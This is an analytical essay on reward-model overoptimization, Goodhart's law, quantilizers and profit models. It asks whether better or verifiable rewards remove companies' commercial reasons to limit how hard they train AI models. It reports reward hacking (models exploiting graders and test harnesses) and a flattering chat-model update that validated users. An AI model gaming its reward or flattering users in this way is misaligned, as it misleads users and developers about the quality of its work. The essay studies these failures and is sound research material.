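# Whether better reward models and verifiable rewards erode commercial incentives for mild optimization

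## Why a company might limit how hard its AI is optimized

Companies that build chatbots and coding assistants first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In a later stage, called post-training, the company scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more common. The score rarely measures exactly what the company wants. If training pushes hard enough toward an imperfect score, the model's scores rise while its work gets worse, and the company has spent money on computing time that damaged its product. This gives the company a commercial reason to stop training early. Better scoring methods might remove that reason, or they might only delay the point at which it applies.

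### Training against a reward

Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that turns inputs (such as a customer's question) into outputs (such as an answer). Reinforcement learning improves the policy in a loop. The policy produces some outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and an algorithm shifts the model's parameters slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The loop then repeats with new outputs from the changed policy. The score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for something the developer cares about but can't compute, such as whether the customer's problem went away.

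The proxy reward often comes from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how highly people (or another AI) would rate an output. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, asks raters which is better, and trains the network to predict their choices. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the standard formula for such noisy choices, in which a rater prefers answer i to answer j with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/β)), where R is an answer's quality and β sets how noisy the rater's choices are. Raters split evenly between equally good answers and almost always choose the better one when the gap in quality is wide.

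For some tasks, a developer does not need a model of people's opinions to assign rewards. A program can run unit tests on the code, or compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, and set the reward based on the result. This is called a verifiable reward, and whatever decides whether the output earns it is called the verifier.

A developer can also use a reward without changing the policy's parameters. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the system delivers the one with the highest score. Setting n to 1 gives the ordinary policy, while raising it into the thousands selects strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on making best-of-n more cautious, describes a common pattern in which performance first rises and then falls as n grows.

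Researchers usually measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point with the KL divergence. For each of the new policy's outputs, they calculate how many times more likely it is under the new policy than under the old one. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose a policy used to give answers from a certain set one time in a thousand, and now gives only those answers, in the same relative proportions as before. Every ratio is then 1,000, so the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

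### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

A software company might train a support chatbot on customer ratings. At first, the ratings match the company's aims, because customers give five stars to answers that fix their problem and one star to rude or rambling ones. Once the easy gains run out, the chatbot raises its average rating by agreeing with customers, praising their questions and promising that their refunds are on the way. Ratings keep rising, but more customers write back a week later to ask where their refund is.

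This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Overoptimization is the late phase, in which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on post-training, describes a real case similar to the invented one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, that made the chat model validate nearly anything a user said. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

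Lambert also distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples, so it does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model has improved at the proxy even on new examples, so testing it on held-out data with the same reward model won't reveal the problem. A company therefore needs a separate measure of quality to know when to stop optimizing.

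In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI tested what happens when optimization targets an imperfect measure of quality. Having people judge every output would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized against only the proxies, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The proxy scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

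The simplest kind of reward error doesn't explain why true quality would fall, rather than level off, under heavy optimization. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, then picking high scores partly means picking lucky noise. Gao and colleagues show that true quality then rises by a fixed share of the rise in the proxy, equal to the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise. With equal variances, the company gets half the improvement that the score indicates, so more optimization still helps. The literature calls this regressional Goodhart, and a company facing no other problem would have no reason to stop except the cost of computing.

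Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces outputs unlike any the reward model was trained on. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would score length highly without limit, and the policy would learn to write essays in reply to yes-or-no questions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, describes two further mechanisms. In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not produce it. Satisfied customers tend to type "thanks", for example, but coaxing customers into typing it does not make them satisfied. In adversarial Goodhart, an intelligent agent manipulates the measure, though Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this. According to *Embedded Agency*, extremal and adversarial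 failures tend to appear only at high optimization power, so a product can pass every test under mild optimization and still fail when optimized harder.

### Ways of optimizing less

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) lists KL penalties and early stopping as the usual practical ways for developers to constrain a system whose reward is wrong. A KL penalty reduces the reward in proportion to the policy's divergence from its starting point, so an odd new behaviour has to earn a lot of reward to outweigh the penalty. Early stopping ends the training run before the reward has finished rising.

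A KL penalty and early stopping may have much the same effect. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on the policy's final KL, so they could have reached the same score by stopping an unpenalized run at the right moment. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

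AI safety researchers arrived at a similar idea from a different worry. Taylor et al. (2016) pose the problem of mild optimization, which is how to design a system that pursues its goal only to a limited degree, without seeking the highest possible score. In an example they take from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a very capable machine told to make 1,000 paperclips might spend every resource it can reach on making sure that it has made 1,000 and that its sensors aren't faulty. People want such a machine to "not try so hard". Taylor et al. call early stopping an ad hoc form of mild optimization. They also observe that many systems of their day were mild only because they weren't capable of optimizing harder, which is not a lasting safeguard.

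An older candidate is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that is good enough. This doesn't rule out extreme options. Taylor et al. imagine a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physics allows, and it would accept that plan because it meets the target. A satisficer might also build a maximizer to do the job, since that would work as well.

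Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer to get around this. It needs a base distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as the replies that human support staff would write, each weighted by how likely they are to write it. The quantilizer ranks those actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from that fraction at random. With q = 1%, the chatbot sends a random reply from the top 1% of what the staff might write. It doesn't seek out the top-scoring reply, which is the one most likely to have fooled the scorer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the score steers the system toward useful results, while the base distribution keeps it near ordinary, predictable behaviour. A strategy that is very unlikely under the base distribution, such as handing the work to a maximizer, rarely comes up.

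*Another view of quantilizers* connects the design to Goodhart's law. Suppose the designer knows only that the score is accurate on average across the base distribution. An action that the base distribution almost never produces could be wildly overrated while barely changing that average, so picking the top-scoring action risks choosing an overrated one. If the errors could be wherever they do the most harm, quantilizing is the best response. It also caps the expected harm, which matters for safety.

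It is hard to find a base distribution that is both safe to sample from and good enough that its best hundredth solves the task. *Embedded Agency* raises another problem, which product managers should recognize. The designer has to choose how much risk to accept, and accepting more seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

### Measuring how hard a system is optimizing

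A developer can measure optimization strength by samples, training steps, computing time, KL divergence or the proxy reward reached, but these measures don't rise in proportion to one another. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Raising n from 1,000 to 60,000 multiplies the cost of sampling by sixty but raises the divergence only from about 6 nats to about 10. A quantilizer with q = 1% has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, regardless of what it costs to run.

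Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and that the method uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. Lambert puts the difference in their experiments at around tenfold. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the original policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts where the last one ended. KL also counts changes unrelated to reward. A new phrasing that the reward model ignores increases KL without changing either score, while a tiny, well-targeted change can transform behaviour and add almost no KL.

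Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare optimization methods. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when measured by proxy score, although reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak gold score. So if a company's best stopping point rose from 5 nats to 50 in the year it switched from best-of-n to reinforcement learning, one couldn't conclude from the figures alone that its rewards had improved.

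### The commercial argument, and how it might expire

Gao and colleagues measured quality, not its commercial value, so applying their curve to a company's behaviour requires a small inference. More optimization uses more computing time, which costs money. If customers pay for true quality, a company that optimizes past the peak is spending money to make its product worse. It should stop slightly before the peak, because the last small improvements bring in less revenue than they cost. The commercial stopping point is the optimization strength at which one more unit adds as much cost as revenue.

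The argument depends on customers noticing quality and paying for it, which they don't always do. Lambert recounts that before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, users in its comparison tests preferred it to the old one. Where flattery sells, a company can have a commercial reason to keep optimizing well after the answers have stopped getting better.

The company also doesn't value restraint for its own sake. In a stylized model, Marklund and colleagues prove that even with a reward that conveys very little about what the designer wants, some amount of constraint can leave the designer better off than having no informed system at all. They call this Goldilocks' Law, and they also point out that constraint limits the value a system can produce. A company uses a KL penalty because its reward is bad, and with a better reward it would want a weaker penalty. This is the basis for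 the claim that commercial restraint lasts only until rewards improve.

The modest version of that claim is that a better reward moves the stopping point outward. The reward stays accurate further from the starting policy, so the company trains harder, but quality still eventually declines. Aouad and colleagues support this with theory and experiments in which the KL divergence worth allowing grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, so each tenfold increase in data raises it by about the same amount. A company in this position keeps a limit on optimization but loosens it every year.

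In a stronger version of this argument, the stopping point disappears. The reward is right everywhere the policy can reach, so true quality never declines and only the computing budget ends a training run. This is a demanding assumption. Gao, posting online as leogao, listed three gaps between a reward model and what people want: it is less reliable on unfamiliar outputs, it fits its own data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect what the raters meant. More data and larger models help with the first two gaps but do little about an answer that merely looks right to the person rating it.

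Marklund and colleagues are even more pessimistic. They grant that a developer can patch any known failure, but argue that a sufficiently capable system has too many possible failures for anyone to list in advance. Their basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells you nothing about the value of another. This is a strong assumption, because people usually value similar outcomes similarly. They extend the proof to clusters of outcomes that share a value and leave more realistic kinds of generalization to later work.

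A company may also move the stopping point outward on only some tasks. A support chatbot might write a database query for one customer and calm down another. A program can check whether the query returns the right rows, but it can't check tact. The company might therefore lift its limits for code and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and keep them for conversation. Even on checkable tasks, though, Lambert reports models exploiting graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task. And a company that sells a single model for both kinds of work can't fully separate them, because training hard on queries changes the same parameters that produce tact.

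## How reward quality sets the most profitable amount of optimization

If a company knew how true quality rises and then falls with more optimization, it could calculate where quality peaks. If it also knew the price it could charge for quality and the cost of optimization, it could calculate the most profitable stopping point. Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the quality curves in their experiments, and these formulas can be used to estimate how far a better reward should move that point.

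### The curves and their peaks

The formulas measure optimization strength by d, the square root of the KL divergence, so a policy 9 nats from its starting point has d = 3. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true reward over the starting policy is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α describes how fast quality rises early on, and β describes how fast the gains shrink as d grows. β mostly reflects extremal Goodhart. If β were zero, quality would keep rising with d.

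Quality peaks where the slope of the curve reaches zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d* = exp(α/β − 1).

Suppose α = 1. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the best-of-n peak from d = 5 to d = 50 and raises the largest possible gain from 2.5 to 25. The reinforcement learning peak is even more sensitive, because β sits inside an exponent. With α = 1 again, β = 0.5 puts the peak at 2.7, β = 0.25 puts it at 20, and β = 0.1 puts it at about 8,100. (The two βs aren't comparable, since one multiplies d and the other multiplies its logarithm.)

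These numbers illustrate the algebra and aren't forecasts. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n only up to n = 60,000, which is about 10 nats, or d = 3.2. Reaching d = 5 would take roughly 200 billion samples per prompt, and reaching d = 50 would take a number of samples with more than a thousand digits. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000 well, though that extends d only a short distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They also warn that both formulas may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately.

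### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues varied only the reward model's size, holding the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly as the reward model grew, with β falling. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so the improvement came from a lower β. Each tenfold increase in the reward model's parameters changed a given coefficient by about the same amount.

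If β kept falling by equal steps, it would reach zero at some finite reward model size and the peak would disappear. Better rewards would then remove the reason to stop optimizing, which is the strong version of the claim. But this extrapolates far beyond the models that were measured, and β may well level off first. The gold standard was also itself a reward model, so a larger proxy could come to match it while reproducing all its errors about what people want.

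More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, though the coefficients showed no clear trend. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same 2,000 gave no improvement.

A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but surprisingly, both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that a company can't set its stopping point based on model size alone, although two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule.

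A developer can also collect fresh labels during training and fit a new reward model to the policy's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues calculate that if the developer does this k times at equal distances, true reward becomes d(α − β log d + β log k). This peaks at d = k·exp(α/β − 1), so four rounds would let the developer train four times as far as one round. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances simply add. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

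### How far more preference data can go

Aouad and colleagues (September 2026) simplify this picture with a single law that covers both data and optimization. The achievable gain grows roughly as σ√(2·min{K, log M}), where K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and σ is the spread in quality among possible answers. This omits a constant that depends on how many of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt.

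The law follows from two limits on how much optimization can improve quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a policy within K nats of its starting point can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K), even if the developer knows quality perfectly. The data set the second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and nothing is known about the rest. The best of m draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average, so the limit is 3.7σ for a thousand draws and only 5.3σ for a million. The lower of the two limits caps the gain, so the K worth allowing grows only with log M.

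They tested the data ceiling with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, too close to √log M to choose between them from the smallest proxy alone, but √log M fit the larger proxies better. It also fit when a third of the labels were wrong, though less closely.

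If this is right, buying more comparisons moves the stopping point slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but √log M by only 1.4. In the earlier example, moving the peak from d = 5 to d = 50 multiplies K by 100. If K must grow in proportion to log M, that means raising the number of comparisons to its hundredth power, which no labelling budget could cover. A company that wants to remove its stopping point needs a different kind of reward, or a reward model that generalizes much better from the comparisons it has.

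In the theory, unlike in the earlier curves, more optimization eventually stops helping but never does harm. The proof assumes a proxy that scores each answer at its expected quality given the data, so an answer that nobody compared gets an average score. A policy can't exploit such a proxy, because the policy's expected proxy reward always equals its expected true reward. Real reward models lack this protection because they score strange outputs with confidence. A reward model that properly accounted for its uncertainty could therefore remove the fall in quality without any more information about what people want.

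Aouad and colleagues assume that quality follows a bell curve and that each answer's quality is independent of the others', but the gold scores were skewed in the four prompts they examined. They also approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed set of sampled answers, and they leave tests with human judges and actual policy training to later work.

### From the best quality to the best profit

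To turn the quality curve into a profit curve, suppose that each unit of true quality brings in revenue p and that computing costs c·d². Profit from best-of-n is then pd(α − βd) − cd², and it is highest at

d* = pα / (2(pβ + c)).

This stylized model combines an assumed cost with a measured curve to show how reward error and computing cost interact. Nobody has fitted it to a company's accounts. The table uses p = 1, α = 1 and c = 0.05.

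| β | d at peak quality | Most profitable d | Quality gain at the most profitable d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| 0 | no peak | 10 | 10 |

Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the amount of optimization at which quality peaks by ten, but raises the most profitable amount only from 3.3 to 8.3. Eliminating reward error altogether would raise it only to 10. With β at 0.1, the company stops when it has captured 89% of the quality available at the peak. With β at 0.01, it stops at 31%, because compute cost has replaced reward error as the limit, and the rest would cost more in computing than customers would pay.

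Reward error accounts for pβ/(pβ + c) of the restraint, and the cost of computing accounts for the rest. The share due to reward error is two thirds in the first row and one sixth in the second. A company in the second row therefore still stops early, but mainly because of the cost of computing.

Computing costs also fall, however. If c falls tenfold to 0.005 while β stays at 0.01, the most profitable stopping point rises to 33, and reward error again accounts for two thirds of the restraint. A higher price for quality has the same effect. In this model, the commercial reason to worry about reward error fades only if rewards improve faster than computing gets cheaper relative to the value of the product. If a company's rewards and computing improve at the same pace, it will train harder every year, but reward error will account for the same share of the restraint.

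The result depends on the shape of the cost curve, and c·d² matches neither method that Gao and colleagues studied. In best-of-n, cost rises with n, and n grows roughly as exp(d² + 1), which is far steeper than c·d². Suppose each sample costs a millionth of what a unit of quality earns. With β = 0.1, the company should stop at about d = 3.2, after 59,000 samples. With a perfect reward, it should stop at 3.3, after about 150,000. A perfect reward therefore more than doubles the computing the company buys but only slightly increases the policy's distance from its starting point.

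Reinforcement learning gives the opposite result. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps, as does the cost. A constant cost s for each unit of d has the same effect as lowering α by s/p, which puts the most profitable point at exp((α − s/p)/β − 1). As β shrinks, this grows without limit, provided that training is worth starting at all. Compute cost would then not replace reward error as the limit on optimization, and the company would train until its budget ran out or the formula stopped holding. This case deserves more weight than the reassuring one in the table because reinforcement learning changes the model itself.

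Revenue may also fail to follow true quality. Suppose customers judge half the product's value by its real quality and half by features that the proxy rewards, such as a confident tone. Proxy scores rise roughly linearly with d. If the slope is α, the company behaves as though β were half its real value, and its stopping point in the first row of the table moves from 3.3 to 5. If customers judge nine tenths of the value by those features, the stopping point is 8.3, well past the peak in real quality, and the quality gain falls from 2.2 to 1.4. A company with undiscerning customers therefore trains as if it had a better reward. p also excludes harm to people who aren't customers.

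### Stopping when the size of the error is uncertain

The profit formula assumes that the company knows β, which it would have to learn by overoptimizing a few times and measuring the damage. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule that needs only an upper limit on how wrong the reward could be. The paper treats the proxy and the true reward as two arrows and measures the error as the angle between them. At an angle of zero, both rewards rank every policy in the same order.

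Early in training, the policy can move straight in the direction of the proxy reward, which also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two is below 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches the limits of what is possible in its environment and has to turn toward whatever direction still raises the proxy. After enough turns, that direction may lower the true reward. The proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour also shrinks as the policy turns. The rule is to stop training when this gain falls below the size of the proxy reward multiplied by the sine of the largest plausible angle. This threshold is half the reward's size at 30 degrees and about a tenth at 6 degrees, so a more accurate reward allows a later stop. At zero degrees, the rule never stops training early.

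This supports the modest claim without relying on fitted curves. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids in which an agent looks for an exit. True reward fell at some point in 19.3% of 30,400 runs without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule guards against the worst reward consistent with the limit, and that caution reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. A company that maximizes average profit would usually accept the one-in-five chance of a drop, unless a drop could do far more damage than an ordinary decline in quality.

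### The same arithmetic in a pay contract

Economists have a similar formula for how strongly an employer should tie pay to measured output. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give it as a benchmark for a worker whose tasks don't interfere with one another. If a unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer, the best piece rate is

b = 1/(1 + rkσ²),

where r is the worker's aversion to risk, k is how steeply the personal cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the measurement. With r = k = 1, cutting the noise from 2 to 0.2 raises the piece rate from 0.33 to 0.83, and perfect measurement raises it to 1. Better measurement justifies stronger incentives.

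The stopping point in the profit model has this form. Its ratio to the stopping point under a perfect reward is 1/(1 + pβ/c), which equals 0.33, 0.83 and 1 for the three rows of the table. This match with the economics of pay does not by itself settle whether firms push harder on any measure as the measure improves.

However, the pay formula's result depends on the worker's aversion to risk. When a noisy measure makes wages vary with luck, a cautious worker wants compensation for the risk, so the employer saves money by tying pay less closely to output. A model in training needs no such compensation. With no risk aversion (r = 0), the best piece rate is 1 no matter how noisy the measure is. The kinds of error also differ, because independent noise in a reward slows the gain from optimization but never turns it into a loss, whereas β describes errors that grow as the policy moves into unfamiliar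 territory. Even for human workers, *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) questions whether firms in uncertain environments use less incentive pay, as the formula predicts.

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) offers a better parallel. In its model, pay depends on something other than what the employer wants, and the contract generally falls short of the ideal even if the worker doesn't mind risk. How far short depends on the relationship between the measure and the employer's objective. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise note that risk aversion isn't essential to their analysis. Even without risk, an employer would also weaken incentives if the worker could waste resources manipulating the measure. A company whose model can hack its reward is in a similar position.

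### Work that the reward leaves out

Holmstrom and Milgrom are better known for analyzing jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure. Their model shows when the critics are right to prefer a flat salary.

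Suppose a measured task is worth B₁ per unit of effort, an unmeasured task is worth B₂, and each extra unit of effort on the first draws s units away from the second. With perfect measurement, the best piece rate for the measured task is B₁ − sB₂, and noise lowers it further. If both tasks are worth 1 and s = 0.8, the best rate is 0.2. Measuring the first task more accurately can't raise the rate above 0.2, because the second task is still unmeasured. If s = 1, the best rate is zero.

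This is the most direct theoretical challenge to the idea that better rewards remove the case for restraint. A company with a flawless checker for code might still not want to train as hard as the checker allows, because the training makes its model give customers curt replies or explain its changes carelessly. The profit model can represent this with an added cost of h·d² for revenue lost on unmeasured work. The stopping point is then pα/(2(pβ + h + c)). With h = 0.05 and the earlier numbers, it rises from 2.5 to 4.5 as β falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A perfect reward for code raises it only to 5, half its value without h. This extension is an inference from the multitask model, and no experiment has measured h.

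The argument depends on s being positive. It is positive for a teacher, who has a fixed number of hours and so must take time for test preparation from something else. But training a neural network on code may teach it habits, such as checking its own work, that improve its answers elsewhere. In that case s is negative, and the formula gives a stronger incentive than the measured task would justify by itself. The sign can differ between pairs of skills, and a company could find it by testing, before and after training, the skills that the reward doesn't measure.

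Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the worker does some useful work without any bonus. A flat salary makes sense for a teacher who enjoys teaching, but not for one who would do nothing unless paid by results. The corresponding assumption for AI is that the starting policy already has some tact and care, which the company could erode by training too hard. This seems reasonable for a model that learned from a vast amount of human writing.

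Two of their remedies have counterparts in AI. One is to give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak ones. A company could do this by training one model hard on code and another gently on conversation. It would then have a commercial reason for restraint only when training the second model. The other remedy is to restrict what a worker may do when performance is hard to measure, since a restriction can substitute for an incentive. A KL penalty and a limit on the tools a model may use are both restrictions of this kind.

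### Whether evaluation can keep up with tools

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI and argues that the problem gets worse as AI systems gain tools. In the paper's model, an output has many dimensions of quality, such as accuracy, courtesy and security, but the evaluator covers only some of them. The AI divides a finite amount of effort among all the dimensions. Its effort on covered dimensions depends partly on the reward and partly on how well training has instilled the developer's goals, while its effort on uncovered dimensions depends only on those instilled goals. The AI therefore puts too little effort into uncovered dimensions, and the developer gets less than the best possible result.

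In Wang and Huang's count, each tool adds at least one dimension (whether the AI uses it correctly), and each interacting pair adds another (whether the AI passes the right output from one tool to the other). If every pair interacts, ten tools give 55 dimensions and a hundred give 5,050. If the company can afford to check five dimensions per tool, its coverage falls from 91% with ten tools to 10% with a hundred. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls toward zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They argue that this is normal because adding a tool costs about the same each time, while checking it against all the existing tools costs more each time.

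If this argument is right, companies will continue to have a commercial reason to limit optimization, because the tools they keep adding will introduce new reward errors. But the proof assumes the growth rates, and its conclusion depends mostly on them.

The number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools only if a constant fraction of all pairs interact. Wang and Huang defend this assumption by ruling out the case in which no tools interact, since combining tools would then be pointless. They don't rule out a fraction that shrinks as tools are added. A calendar tool might interact with email and a contact list but not with a compiler or an image editor, however many such tools the company adds. If each tool interacts with five others, a hundred tools have 350 dimensions and a thousand have 3,500, so a budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools can maintain coverage.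 Even if the fraction is constant, coverage can stay high for a while when the fraction is small. If a tenth of all pairs interact, the same five checks per tool cover 84% of the dimensions at a hundred tools, and coverage doesn't fall to 10% until there are about a thousand.

On the cost side, Wang and Huang assume that each dimension of quality needs its own spending, but an end-to-end check can cover many interactions at once. If a customer's invoice arrives with the right total at the right address, then the database, calculator and email tools probably worked together correctly. Wang and Huang answer that an overall score is a single number and so covers only one dimension. This confuses how much information a score contains with how well it directs effort. In their own model, the developer's objective is a single number, a weighted sum of all the dimensions, and an AI rewarded with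 that number would divide its effort perfectly. The difficulty is that nobody can calculate the right overall score. This is the ordinary problem of an imperfect reward, and it need not grow quadratically.

A company can also choose what to check. Leaving two thousand interactions unchecked costs it nothing if no customer triggers them, but a single unchecked interaction between a payment tool and a refund tool could cost it a great deal. If it checks the interactions that most affect revenue, it can keep a high share of revenue covered even as the share of dimensions covered falls toward zero.

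Even within the model, the loss can shrink as coverage falls. Suppose all dimensions matter equally, quality grows with the square root of effort, and nine tenths of the AI's motivation on a covered dimension comes from the reward. The model's equations then give the developer 77% of the attainable quality when the evaluator covers half of the dimensions, 58% when it covers a tenth, and 96% when it covers a thousandth. In the last case almost every dimension is uncovered, so the AI neglects them all equally and divides its effort among them in nearly the right proportions. For the loss to keep growing, the reward on the few covered dimensions has to become stronger as coverage shrinks. That may happen in practice, but Wang and Huang don't assume it or prove it.

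They are right in their narrower conclusion that a reward that ignores some part of the work will draw effort away from it, so long as effort on one part comes at the expense of another. They also propose giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring quality on dimensions that the evaluator ignores, but they report no results from this test. Until someone runs it, the claim that tools create new reward errors faster than companies can fix them is a plausible hypothesis.

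### When rare errors are enormous

The arguments so far assume that keeping a policy close to its starting point limits the damage a bad reward can do. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this holds depends on how often the reward contains very large errors. The paper models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. If the error has a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the frequency of large errors falls at least exponentially with their size. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, the frequency falls more slowly, so very large errors are still rare but more common than in the light-tailed case.

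If a reward's error exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t², one output in 100 million has an error above 10,000. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of about 0.01 nats. Producing errors above a million one time in 100,000 gives the same gain with an even smaller divergence. If the errors were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.01 nats could raise the average by no more than 0.14 standard deviations.

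Kwa and colleagues prove that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence, while true quality is no better than at the start. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the policy barely moves. They find the same pattern when the system selects outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of true quality and have sufficiently heavy tails, raising the threshold eventually returns average quality to where it began, because almost all the selected outputs passed due to errors in the proxy.

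By contrast, if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. A company with such a reward would have no reason except cost to stop optimizing. Two rewards that are equally accurate on ordinary outputs can therefore need very different limits on optimization, depending on errors so rare that ordinary testing would miss them.

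To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model would badly overrate. Producing the best one they found 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out a worse one.

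Their theorem shows that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, which leaves room for real improvement. They worry more about developers who fix the divergence at a target value. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy trained that way gains more reward by making its rare hacks more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers, so quality suffers. They also concede that errors don't seem to be independent of quality in practice, although their hopeful result requires that independence.

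A bounded reward removes this danger. If a unit test gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, no output can earn a reward of 10,000, and a policy that cheats one time in a thousand gains at most a thousandth of a point. The policy can still cheat every time, but that requires a large change in behaviour, which a KL penalty would penalize. Bounds are a drawback when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, because a trading system with a capped reward, for example, has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

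Companies usually judge whether a reward model has improved by its average accuracy, which is a poor measure of rare, extreme errors. A new reward model could agree with human raters more often than the old one and also overrate a few inputs enormously. The company would feel justified in training harder against it, even though the most profitable amount of optimization might have fallen.

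## Reward-model ensembles, larger reward models and better labels

A better reward can change the curve of true quality in three ways. It can move the peak outward, so that the company profits from training harder. It can raise the peak without moving it outward, which improves the product but leaves the company with the same reason to stop. It can also make quality fall more slowly past the peak, so that stopping late does less harm. Only an outward move directly supports the claim that better rewards erode restraint, and experiments often report a single final score that could reflect any of the three changes.

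### How an ensemble scores an answer

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same output. The developer usually trains them on the same comparisons but with different random seeds, which set some of the starting parameters and the order of the data. Where the comparisons determine the right score, the models agree. On an output unlike anything in the data, each model's score depends more on its random seed, so the scores tend to differ. Disagreement is therefore a sign that an output is unfamiliar, which is when extremal Goodhart causes harm.

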